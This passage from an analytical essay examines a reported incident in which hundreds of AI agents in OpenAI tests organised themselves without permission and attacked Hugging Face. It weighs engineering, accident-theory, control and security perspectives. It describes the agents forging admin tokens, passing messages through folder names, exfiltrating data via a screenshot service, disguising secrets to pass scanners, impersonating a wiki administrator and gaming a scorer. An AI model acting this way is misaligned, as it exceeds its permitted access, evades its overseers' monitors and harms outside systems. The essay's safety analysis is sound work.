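The remaining argument is that if agents can organise themselves, tests of single agents do not reveal what a group can do. Nobody can test the group in advance either, because it doesn't exist until the agents form it. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares testing single agents to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks and neglected the system they formed. It argues that the European Union's AI Act makes the same mistake by concentrating on individual models.

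Aircraft makers test the assembled aircraft as well as its components, but they decide what to assemble. In July, nobody at OpenAI chose how many agents would work together or who would direct them. One Useful Thing, whose author teaches managers and had expected that people would need to design such organisations carefully, concludes that organising work is just another thing AI can learn.

The essay *AI: the swarm is here* explains how a group of AI agents can coordinate without a leader who understands the whole plan. When one agent posts a discovery on a message board, all the others can use it, so the group can coordinate as long as useful information lasts and spreads.

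### An illustration of shared search

The earlier comparison of isolated and communicating agents gave each agent a fixed chance of making a discovery. Counting tries instead shows how much protection an operator gets from limiting each agent's run. In the following example, only the number of agents comes from the incident; the other numbers are illustrative. An attack again needs three separate discoveries, or steps. Each try at a step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and each of 1,200 agents can make 50 tries at each step before its run ends.

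The chance that one agent completes a given step is

$$q = 1-(1-0.0001)^{50} \approx 0.00499,$$

or about 1 in 200. It has to complete all three, so its chance of carrying out the attack is

$$q^3 \approx 1.24 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 1 in 8 million. Many engineers would be satisfied with that. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q^3)^{1200} \approx 0.00015,$$

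which is still only about 1 in 6,700.

Agents that share every finding have $1{,}200 \times 50 = 60{,}000$ tries at each step between them. The chance that somebody completes a given step is

$$Q = 1-(1-0.0001)^{60{,}000} \approx 0.9975,$$

and the chance that the group completes all three is

$$Q^3 \approx 0.99.$$

Sharing has made success more than 6,000 times as likely, although no agent has become any more capable.

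An attack that needs only one step gives a very different result.

| | Chance of success, one step | Chance of success, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.5% | 1 in 8 million |
| 1,200 isolated agents | 99.75% | 0.015% |
| 1,200 agents that share every finding | 99.75% | 99% |
| One agent with all 60,000 tries at each step | 99.75% | 99% |

For a one-step attack, sharing affects how many agents benefit but not whether any agent succeeds. On average, about six of the 1,200 isolated agents would find the way through, whereas every agent in a group that shared findings could use it.

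The last row of the table shows that a single agent with the entire budget does exactly as well as the group, so in this model the agents gain nothing from teamwork except the ability to pool their tries. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told CBS News that a colony of bees may be better viewed as having a single mind, and in this calculation a group of agents is likewise equivalent to one agent with a very large budget. Pooling matters if an operator limits the length of each run as a safeguard, because the limit of 50 tries works well against isolated agents but fails completely against agents that share.

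The model also makes assumptions that favor the group: tries are independent, communication is accurate and has no overhead, every finding is useful to everyone, and nobody notices the attack and intervenes. If copies of one AI model duplicate so much effort that 1,200 agents produce only as many distinct tries as 60 would (3,000 at each step), the group's chance of success falls from 99% to about 1.7%. That is still more than 2,000 times the chance for 60 isolated agents.

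In Kim and colleagues' study of ordinary teamwork among agents, a single agent was the better choice for tasks with sequential steps if it could succeed alone at least 45% of the time (reported in Fortune, 2025). An agent with a 1 in 8 million chance is far below that threshold, so the finding doesn't give a reason to expect a group to do worse. But it also doesn't show that a real group would do as well as the model predicts.

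### Is there really a group?

A commenter in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* denies that any group dynamic caused the attack. The commenter thinks each agent wanted the attack because it cared more about its goal than about breaking the law or causing damage. If so, improving the individual agents would solve the whole problem.

Most of the agents METR sampled expected to learn something useful for their own tasks, which partly supports the view that they cooperated for their own benefit. That view is harder to square with the experiments that could help only other agents. METR notes that a lone agent could not have done some of these experiments at all, so even if each agent's motives explain why it joined, they don't explain everything the group was able to find out. War on the Rocks warns against reading loyalty into this behaviour, but still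 finds it troubling that no operator seems to have specified it.

The commenter may still be right about the remedy. If every agent had refused to attack other people's systems, the group would not have attacked Hugging Face, however well organised it was. Bariach and Law would reply that individual good behaviour is not enough, because steps that each look harmless could add up to something harmful. The July incident is poor evidence for that reply. Many of the agents knew they were acting outside their intended scope, so the incident doesn't show whether well-behaved agents would do harm together.

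### Rebuilding after disruption

Operators usually shut off or replace a faulty component, assuming this will stop whatever it was doing. But a group of agents may carry on, as OpenAI's agents did after the company wiped their message board and after the wiki's moderators deleted their posts.

Part of the reason is that the group's memory is stored outside its members. METR explains that when a sandbox reset, the agent inside lost its recent memory and the matching part of its transcript, but anything it had posted stayed on the board. Leadership could also pass from one agent to another. By 11 July, the main coordinator's share of all assignments had fallen to about 5%, as its activity declined and other agents took charge of the attack.

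Redwood Research extends this idea to later generations of models, arguing that unsanctioned coordination in the near future could help more capable models take control later, even if the agents involved are mostly short-sighted. These agents might compromise security systems, establish a lasting foothold inside an AI company, or spread ideas that later models pick up. OpenAI's discovery that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels makes the last possibility more plausible, but the wider argument is a forecast.

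Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. This is the best evidence against the group's resilience. It had replaced its message board and its coordinator before, but it did not recover from losing so many members at once. METR also attributes the decline to the attack having produced nothing useful about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. To stop such a group, an operator would probably do better to end all the runs at once than to remove its channels one by one, provided the operator knows which runs belong to it.

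## What is the case that they are only complex engineered systems?

People who deny that coordinating agents are a new kind of hazard mostly accept METR's account of what the agents did in July. They disagree with the other side about what explains the behaviour and whether better engineering would have prevented it.

### Ordinary faults

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI made a series of mistakes. It gave agents tasks they could not solve, connected their sandboxes to a package store that did not keep users apart, switched off safeguards for the test, and resumed testing two days after finding a break-in. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) concludes that the agents were not properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. He thinks "cheating" and "hacking" are the wrong words for what they did.

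OpenAI's later tests support much of this explanation. The company tested its current monitor of agents' written reasoning and found that it would probably have detected the dangerous activity more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, according to the security news site CyberInsider. An existing tool could therefore have prevented the attack if somebody had acted on its alerts.

But these faults explain the agents' opportunity better than what they did with it. According to OpenAI, agents took over its package server, Artifactory, on 26 June. An agent sent the server a genuine login token and a forged administrator token. The forgery had an invalid signature, but the server returned a valid token with full rights. OpenAI blocked this flaw, reported it to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, and removed the shared login. Within days of the restart, agents were writing messages in folder names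 instead of files and had reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

"Badly configured" does not quite describe an unknown flaw in another company's product, since no checklist of known weaknesses would have included it. However, OpenAI left the same product within reach of every sandbox after agents had already taken it over once. The failure of two narrow repairs is weak evidence of what a broader one would have achieved.

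The forum post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to consider the problem "mostly prosaic". It also notes that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. This omission may account for some of the disagreement, since OpenAI's report reads like a chain of software vulnerabilities, while METR's also shows agents discussing how to use them.

Ordinary faults are enough to explain why the attack was possible, and probably why nobody stopped it. They don't explain why the agents so quickly found alternatives to what OpenAI had blocked. The argument shows that this incident was preventable, but not that fixing such faults would work against agents that were better at finding alternatives.

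### Fixed objectives and badly stated limits

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026): "AI agents don't go rogue. That's something only humans do." Desai argues that software with a fixed objective will pursue every option its designers have not ruled out, and that computer scientists have known this for decades.

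Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* describes two other cases in which systems did what their objectives required. It argues that trading algorithms contributed to a market crash by optimising for speed and profit, and that YouTube's recommendation system promoted controversy because it was maximising engagement.

Desai is also concerned about responsibility, because headlines about rogue agents suggest that the companies could have done little, when those companies decided what their software was allowed to do. Newport goes further and wants strict liability for any damage such systems cause, so that a company could not excuse itself by pointing to an agent's strange reasoning.

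The limits on an agent are difficult to state. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an agent booking gym classes for its user. The agent discovered that the booking software did not enforce the restrictions it displayed, and booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation. CSIRO accepts that more rules may help, but argues that nobody can predict every route an agent might find. An agent also has to recognise when a rule applies. In one set of tests, Anthropic told its agents that they were in a simulation but mistakenly connected them to real systems.

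OpenAI's report describes an agent that took an unlikely route to data that had come from a Hugging Face server. The agent put a small web page containing a script inside a very long web address, then got a public screenshot service to open the address. The script fetched the data, and the agent read it off the resulting picture. Nobody would have thought to prohibit that route in advance, but a general rule against contacting outside systems covers it, and a sandbox with no outside connection enforces the rule. Desai's advice therefore works well for sealed tests, but less well for an agent whose job is to deal with outside systems.

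Some of the limits were also quite clear. The agents on the German wiki had instructions not to post anything, and the ExploitGym agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. The objective was also less fixed than it is in *WarGames*. Although the July agents already had flags that would have passed, they spent days trying to satisfy a check that existed only in their interpretation of a research paper. The designers had not written down that objective or the agents' interest in helping one another meet it.

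The argument is most convincing about responsibility, which does not depend on whether the hazard is new. The owner of an escaped tiger is liable for the damage even though nobody can predict what a tiger will do. The argument is also right that poorly specified objectives are an old problem, but engineers may still lack a reliable solution after knowing about it for decades.

### Does the claim need agents with a will?

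Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the important issues. He still finds the incidents worrying. In one of his examples, agents on the German wiki impersonated an administrator by registering a nearly identical username with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e".

An essay in Breakthrough Journal explains the July attack without referring to will. Its two authors, who usually write about environmental risks and claim no expertise in AI, argue that the models learned these tactics in training, where cheating earned rewards if nobody detected it. Impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and a poor sandbox then made the behaviour worse. The essay compares such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft to extremes to learn when it will fail.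 It points out that every high-profile incident came from training or testing, and that no clear evidence shows dangerous misbehaviour by released models with reasonable safeguards.

All of this could be true without weakening the case for a difference in kind, because that case depends on what agents do rather than what they want. For example, a log is unreliable if the agent it describes can alter it, whatever leads the agent to do so.

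Bacteria are a useful comparison because nobody thinks they have intentions. A drug that cures almost every patient may work much less well years later, because the bacteria that survived it have multiplied. Doctors therefore can't assume the cure rate will last, and have to keep testing for resistance. Similarly, if agents kept finding ways around a barrier, engineers couldn't treat its failure rate as fixed.

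The explanation from training may make the problem more worrying. War on the Rocks points out that a system which optimises for a good evaluation, and expects to be graded, can conceal a shortcut simply as a means to its objective. Developers could hope that concealment would be rare if it required malice, but if rewarding good scores can cause it, any developer who trains agents this way might produce it.

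The comparison with test flights is less persuasive. A wing bends the same way under a given load whether or not anyone is measuring it, so a test flight gives good evidence about later flights. The July agents reasoned at length about how they would be measured, so their behavior in a test may be weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. The comparison still gives a good reason not to treat a test with the safeguards off as a measure of how released products behave.

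Techdirt and Breakthrough Journal make a good case against claims that agents felt loyal to a group or wanted to rebel. Their arguments barely weaken the engineering claim, which doesn't assume that agents have a will.

### Training to collaborate

A reader commenting on Newport's post asks why anyone should call the collaboration emergent, since OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to work with other agents. Another replies that models have long delegated work to helpers, but that it is new for hundreds of agents, each with its own task, to organise themselves without a manager.

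OpenAI's description of its training supports parts of both comments. OpenAI intends its agents to remain isolated in most settings, but for some fraction of the training examples, it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. This authorised teamwork begins when one agent assigns work through a channel that OpenAI provides. The July agents had no manager or channel when they started, so they created both themselves.

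But they may have had some practice. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was in training during the weeks when agents were using the first unauthorised board.

Calling the behaviour "built in" can therefore mislead. An engineer who builds a function into a pump specifies when that function should switch on and can test whether it does. OpenAI rewarded collaboration in certain settings, then discovered where else it occurred. Nobody designed the messaging through folder names, although training probably made it more likely.

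If training in teamwork caused the behaviour, a model without that training should show much less of it. AISI's runs can't test this, because Anthropic also builds teams of agents and the public knows little about how Mythos 5 was trained. A developer could test it directly by putting saved versions of one model, from before and after teamwork training, in copies of the same sealed network. If only the later version set up message boards, developers would have a clear way to reduce the risk, although they would lose some useful teamwork.

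This argument is strong against the view that the coordination had no identifiable cause, but it does little to defend existing safety methods, which provide no way to calculate how far a behaviour rewarded in one setting will spread to others.

### Accident theory and one control loop

Another view is that agents only defeat older methods that look for broken parts, which accident theorists moved beyond long ago. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), by a historian of hacking, applies Perrow's theory to what happened in July. It argues that complex systems inevitably produce such accidents, and that people should learn from the ones whose causes they can reconstruct. It proposes a network for responding to incidents involving AI agents, like the one computer scientists built over many years after the Morris worm of 1988.

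The incident fits Perrow's theory only loosely. He described operators who could not understand what was happening. In June, OpenAI's responders understood a good deal about what the agents were doing and still advised against stopping the run. This looks more like the management failure that Hopkins saw at Three Mile Island. Perrow also thought society might have to redesign or abandon technologies that produce such accidents, but the foundation's essay argues that accepting the accidents may cost less.

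Leveson's STAMP is a better candidate because it already covers controllers that make decisions and accidents in which nothing breaks. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe drew on Leveson's work to argue that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, since harm also depends on the people and institutions around it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applied the method to loss of control over AI seven months before the July attack. It uses STAMP mainly because STAMP represents people, organisations and machines as one control structure. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post that shares its title with one of Leveson's books, adds that loss of control usually unfolds over time, and advises analysts to "think up the chain" from the event to the systems around it.

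The loop between OpenAI's responders and the ExploitGym tests shows what this kind of analysis can do.

| Part of the loop | In the ExploitGym tests |
|---|---|
| What must never happen | An agent acts on a system outside its sandbox |
| Controller | The staff responsible for responding to incidents |
| Commands | Stop the tests, restart the tests |
| Process under control | The agents in their sandboxes |
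| Feedback | Alerts from security monitoring |
| Process model | The agents' activity is unusual but does not require a halt |

The last row is an inference from what the staff did. The rest comes from OpenAI's account.

Leveson's method lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and three of them occurred. On 27 June, the staff did not give the stop command when they needed to. On 5 July, they took the server offline, but only eight days after the first alert and after the server had failed. On 7 July, OpenAI gave the restart command when it was dangerous to do so, because the sandboxes still shared a package store that could carry messages.

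Gaps in what people knew help explain why each command seemed reasonable. The responders' alerts came from a tool that watched network traffic, while the monitor that could have read the agents' reasoning was not running. Their picture of the agents was also out of date. In an interview for *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois said OpenAI had relied on a judgement made at the start of the test. He thinks each new capability an agent acquires should lead to a reassessment of what it can do and whether the task should continue. The leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered.

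The analysis also suggests a fix, and OpenAI has adopted something like it. According to CyberInsider, staff must now halt a run after a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Previously, a run continued until somebody decided to stop it.

STAMP can even explain the agents' behaviour, because each agent is itself a controller with a process model of the test it is taking. The July agents' model wrongly included a scorer that read their transcripts, and much of their odd behaviour would have been sensible if a scorer had been reading them. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same sort of error when they thought a valve was closed.

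The first difficulty is drawing the diagram. Before the tests restarted, an analyst who relied on OpenAI's design would have drawn no lines between agents, but within three days agents were sending one another assignments. 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs, and the analyst can't know in advance which will matter. The cautious solution is to draw the whole group as one box, which hides how the group works but avoids assuming that its members are separate.

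Blocking routes individually has a limit that W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), described in the 1950s. Suppose that a process can produce $D$ different disturbances and a controller has $R$ different responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, then

$$\text{number of possible outcomes} \ge \frac{D}{R}.$$

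If there are 1,000 routes out of a sandbox and the operator has 10 possible responses, at least 100 outcomes remain, but the operator wants only the one in which nothing gets out. Stopping the run avoids this limit because the outcome is then the same whichever route the agents were trying, so Ashby's condition no longer holds. The responders could halt the tests without understanding every trick, as long as they found out in time that a halt was necessary.

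That makes feedback the most serious difficulty. The monitor that would probably have caught the July agents works by reading their reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise. Analysts using STAMP are supposed to consider false feedback, but with equipment they would look for something like a faulty sensor or a misleading light. Agents are the process being controlled, and they might produce reassuring feedback themselves. Leveson and Young's extension of STAMP to deliberate attackers deals with a similar threat, so analysts would have a starting point. They would still have to measure how well agents can mislead a monitor, because the diagram doesn't show this.

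This is the strongest counterargument. It refutes the claim that all existing safety methods assume passive parts, and it explains most of the human failures. It leaves open whether anyone can keep the diagram complete, or trust the feedback, once agents get better at hiding what they do.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species that people had to subdue.

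On accidents, the essay argues that safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that regulators often enforce the limits. One example is a tool the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions partly repeated what doctors already knew. According to the essay, better auditing should catch more such errors.

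They predict that people and organisations will remain in charge of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of many jobs. Misalignment occurs when AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. They think the main defences against it lie outside the model, for instance in better cybersecurity, and they regard a catastrophe caused by misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

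The July attack exposed a gap in the argument about accidents. Slow adoption protects hospitals and banks from systems they haven't yet adopted, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system its developer is still testing. Hugging Face was attacked even though it had not adopted OpenAI's research model.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking, because its progress is so uneven.

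In their new essay, they distinguish alignment, which changes the model itself, from control, which restrains it from outside. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that additional money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they consider controlling AI agents an unsolved problem, and reject the common view among security professionals that companies need only apply 30-year-old methods. They call for research into better methods, tools that make existing methods easier to use, and changes within companies so that people use them.

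On the two-part test for a new kind of problem, Narayanan and Kapoor think the isolation assumption failed in July and that adjustments would have restored it. For more capable agents, they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if companies and governments invest enough. That is a forecast, and someone who expects the research to fail could accept everything else they say and still conclude that the problem is new in kind.

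They also think the incidents support what they call continuity, meaning that troubling behaviour became obvious while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If this holds, companies would get warnings before the worst accidents. But the evidence is one-sided, because any agents that hid well would not appear in the record. OpenAI also did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended, although those agents had barely tried to hide from people.

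### How much evidence does the claim need?

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942, scientists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether an explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared how fast such a reaction could release energy with how fast the atmosphere would lose it. They calculated that the reaction would die out, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

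The essay argues for similar discipline about AI. Its main example is a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. It agrees that people should investigate such possibilities, but argues that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that almost any precaution can seem worthwhile once extinction is a possible outcome.

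The incidents are excellent evidence that agents coordinated without permission, but much weaker evidence that better engineering could not have stopped them. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes a shift from the first claim to the second, as people who first discussed agents getting around safeguards began to cite the same behaviour as a sign that AI may become hard to control at all. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares the incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. This is a reasonable argument that there are more incidents, but a larger number would not make them a different kind of problem.

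Some invented figures show why the July attack is weak evidence on this point. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that coordination is new in kind, so that no adjustment to existing methods could reliably keep agents apart. Agents would probably escape from a poor sandbox either way, say with a 90% chance if the observer's suspicion is correct and 80% if it isn't. After an escape, the observer's confidence should become

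$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 11\%.$$

Now suppose that the agents had been in the best sandbox that engineers know how to build, and that the chances of their linking up were 50% and 5%. The result would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%.$$

An escape from a weak sandbox and an escape from a strong one look the same in a newspaper, but only the second should change an observer's mind very much. Bethe and his colleagues could use known physics to work out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. No comparable theory predicts what agents will do, so researchers would have to rely on experiments with strong isolation instead.

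Outsiders can't easily run those experiments or inspect the records, and it is fairer to demand extraordinary evidence from people who have access to the data. One commenter on a forum copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticises OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on the investigators. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

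The demand for evidence also depends on the decision. Someone who claims that no existing method can be repaired should have to supply strong evidence. A company that wants to run thousands of agents beside a live network should have to show that the agents will act independently of one another, just as aircraft makers have to show that failures are independent.

Some critics reject the severe predictions. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, told the writer Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the existential risk from AI is "made-up" and about as worrying as an alien landing. His argument is about how likely a disaster is, so he could be right even if agents broke an assumption of safety engineering.

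Most of the other critics think this kind of hazard is familiar but still serious. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that "normal" does not mean mundane, and that even the existential threats other people predict are valid worries. Breakthrough Journal warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging risk. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause human extinction because it found too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and nuclear war has been a familiar kind of danger for some eighty years.

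## Are there closer precedents than reactors and aircraft?

Auditors expect some of the people they check to lie, and banks expect robbers to pick the branch with the worst locks. AI agents that coordinate without approval may be strange to engineers trained on pumps and relays but familiar to people in fields like auditing and bank security, whose methods might be useful.

Closer precedents are most likely to come from the economics of pricing and trading software, computer security, the design of computer networks that must keep working when some machines are faulty, and the economics of employees conspiring against an employer.

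### Pricing programs that learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs competed in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates of how profitable each price would be in the long run, given the prices in the previous period. After every sale it adjusted one entry in the table. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose one at random, less often as time went on.

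In the main version, two firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged a little over 1.9. The programs chose from 15 prices. They started with no information about the market, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

The researchers measured the result by comparing the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profit under competition, $\pi^N$, and under monopoly, $\pi^M$:

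$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average was between 0.7 and 0.9.

These programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is stronger evidence of collusion than high profits alone, since badly trained programs might earn high profits only because they hadn't learned to undercut each other. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. It also fell sharply when the programs gave little weight to future profits.

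In a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, though.

Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They used adoption decisions at the stations' headquarters to account for possible differences between adopters and other stations that could also affect profits. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped a station with no competitors too, so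 the pattern suggests weaker competition. The researchers could not examine the software itself, and two of them, Clark and Ershov, say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

Pricing agents built on language models don't need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents weren't told to avoid competing, and they weren't told that their rival was also software. Within 300 periods they were charging more than the competitive price. One version of the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The other repeated the importance of profit, and agents given that version earned profits close to a monopoly's.

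When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect what it does, which Newport doubted for the July agents. An August 2026 update to the study reports that the main results hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related work in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating directly.

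Much of this applies to the July incident. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because, of the models they tried, it was the best at setting prices for a monopolist. Such a test cannot reveal collusion, because a monopolist has no competitors to collude with. As Calvano and colleagues point out, competition law usually targets explicit agreements, and these programs never make one.

But a pricing program can only set a price, and the only message it receives is its rival's price. Analysts therefore know the only channel the programs can use to coordinate, and the programs can't find another. A regulator could in principle weaken that channel by limiting what the programs remember.

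### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 1,000 points, or 9%, below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. In a joint report, the two main US market regulators traced the worst of the fall to an investment firm's use of a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

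High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings hardly changed. The regulators found that the selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Others have disputed how much this one seller mattered, but the programs could make the crash worse without anyone intending one.

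The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to rise. The pause was enough because the programs, unlike OpenAI's agents, had no shared aim to return to. The agents rebuilt their message board after the company wiped it.

The Flash Crash is a good precedent for accidental interactions between programs, but a poor one for a group of AI systems that rebuilds what an operator removes.

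### An intelligent attacker

Computer security has never assumed that components are passive. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. He noted that a program without permission to send messages could still signal to another by locking and unlocking a file, or by varying the speed of a shared computer. Such routes are called covert channels, and the package server in July had many of them.

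The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers required designers of the most secure systems to search for covert channels and estimate their speed. The criteria treated more than 100 bits per second as high and less than one bit per second as acceptable for most uses. That lower limit suits an operator worried about somebody copying a large collection of secret documents, but it is too generous for agents that need only a password, which a channel that slow can carry in minutes.

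Security specialists would also recognise how the July agents tried to get around checks. When a scanner rejected files containing a secret token, one agent decided to disguise part of the token. Another looked for internet connections that might pass as home connections, because Hugging Face was blocking the ones it had tried. METR describes these evasions as fairly short-sighted, since the agents mostly dealt with whatever was blocking their next step. Human intruders also often focus on the next obstacle.

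Copies of a program have looked for one another before. Conficker, a piece of malicious software, infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Each day, every copy calculated the same new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Defenders worked out the formula and began registering the addresses first, so Conficker's makers released a version that generated 50,000 a day. The copies needed no trust or payment to work together. But people had written their method of finding one another in advance, so defenders could predict it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, came up with a new method themselves when OpenAI blocked one they were using.

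AI agents resemble employees more than intruders, because an operator has to give them access before they can do anything useful. Security specialists call the danger from people with authorized access "insider threat", and aviation has faced it. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to keep intruders out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators responded by recommending that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times.

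A two-person rule works because the second person probably doesn't want what the first one wants. Insider-threat programmes assume that traitors are rare, that colleagues might notice them, and that fear of prison deters many others. These programmes still sometimes fail badly. The FBI once asked Robert Hanssen to help find the spy who was betraying its sources to Moscow, not knowing that it was Hanssen himself.

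Agents willing to break the rules were not rare on the July message board, and none is known to have warned a human. Insider-threat programmes offer little protection to an office where nine out of ten people would help commit a crime, and a second agent in a cockpit would be little use if it were a copy of the first.

Basic security methods don't depend on other agents being trustworthy. An agent without access to a password store can't take anything from it, even if many other agents cooperate with it. Security is therefore the closest of the four precedents for containing agents, but a weaker one for having agents monitor each other.

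### Machines that send false messages

Another precedent came partly from aviation. In the 1970s, NASA paid for research on an aircraft computer made of several machines that would check one another. The researchers realised that a broken machine might do something worse than stop, such as sending different readings to different neighbours. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which compares the machines to generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Engineers now call such arbitrary failures Byzantine faults.

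Three machines can't reliably agree if one of them is faulty and may send conflicting messages. Suppose machine A tells B to open a valve and tells C to close it. B asks C what A said, and C truthfully answers "close". B now has one message for each option. It would have the same messages if A had told both machines to open the valve and C had misreported the instruction, so B can't tell which machine is faulty. With a fourth machine, B has three reports to compare and can follow the majority.

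The general rule is that a system needs $3f+1$ machines to survive $f$ faulty ones. Suppose there are $n$ machines. A machine that is collecting replies can't wait for more than $n-f$ of them, because the faulty ones may never answer. But the $f$ missing replies might come from good machines that are merely slow, in which case all $f$ faulty machines are among those that did reply. That leaves $n-2f$ good replies, which have to outnumber the faulty ones:

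$$n - 2f > f, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 3f+1.$$

A system of four machines can therefore tolerate one faulty machine among them, and a system of seven can tolerate two. Some systems need fewer machines, for instance if messages always arrive on time and carry signatures that nobody can forge.

This theory is more pessimistic than the fault trees used for reactors. It assumes that faulty machines may behave in the most harmful way possible, including by conspiring with one another, and its guarantee still holds as long as there are no more than $f$ of them.

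That condition is hard to meet with AI agents. Suppose an operator has several agents vote on whether a request is safe, and each wrongly approves a dangerous request 1% of the time. If they err independently, the chance of more bad votes than the system can tolerate is about 1 in 1,700 with four agents and 1 in 29,000 with seven. If they all run the same model and err on the same requests, the chance is 1 in 100 however many agents vote.

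*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, made the technique fast enough for ordinary use. It assumed that machines fail independently and, to make that more likely, advised giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. The AI equivalent would be using models from different companies. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separate programmers made the same mistakes, suggests that this would help less than one might hope.

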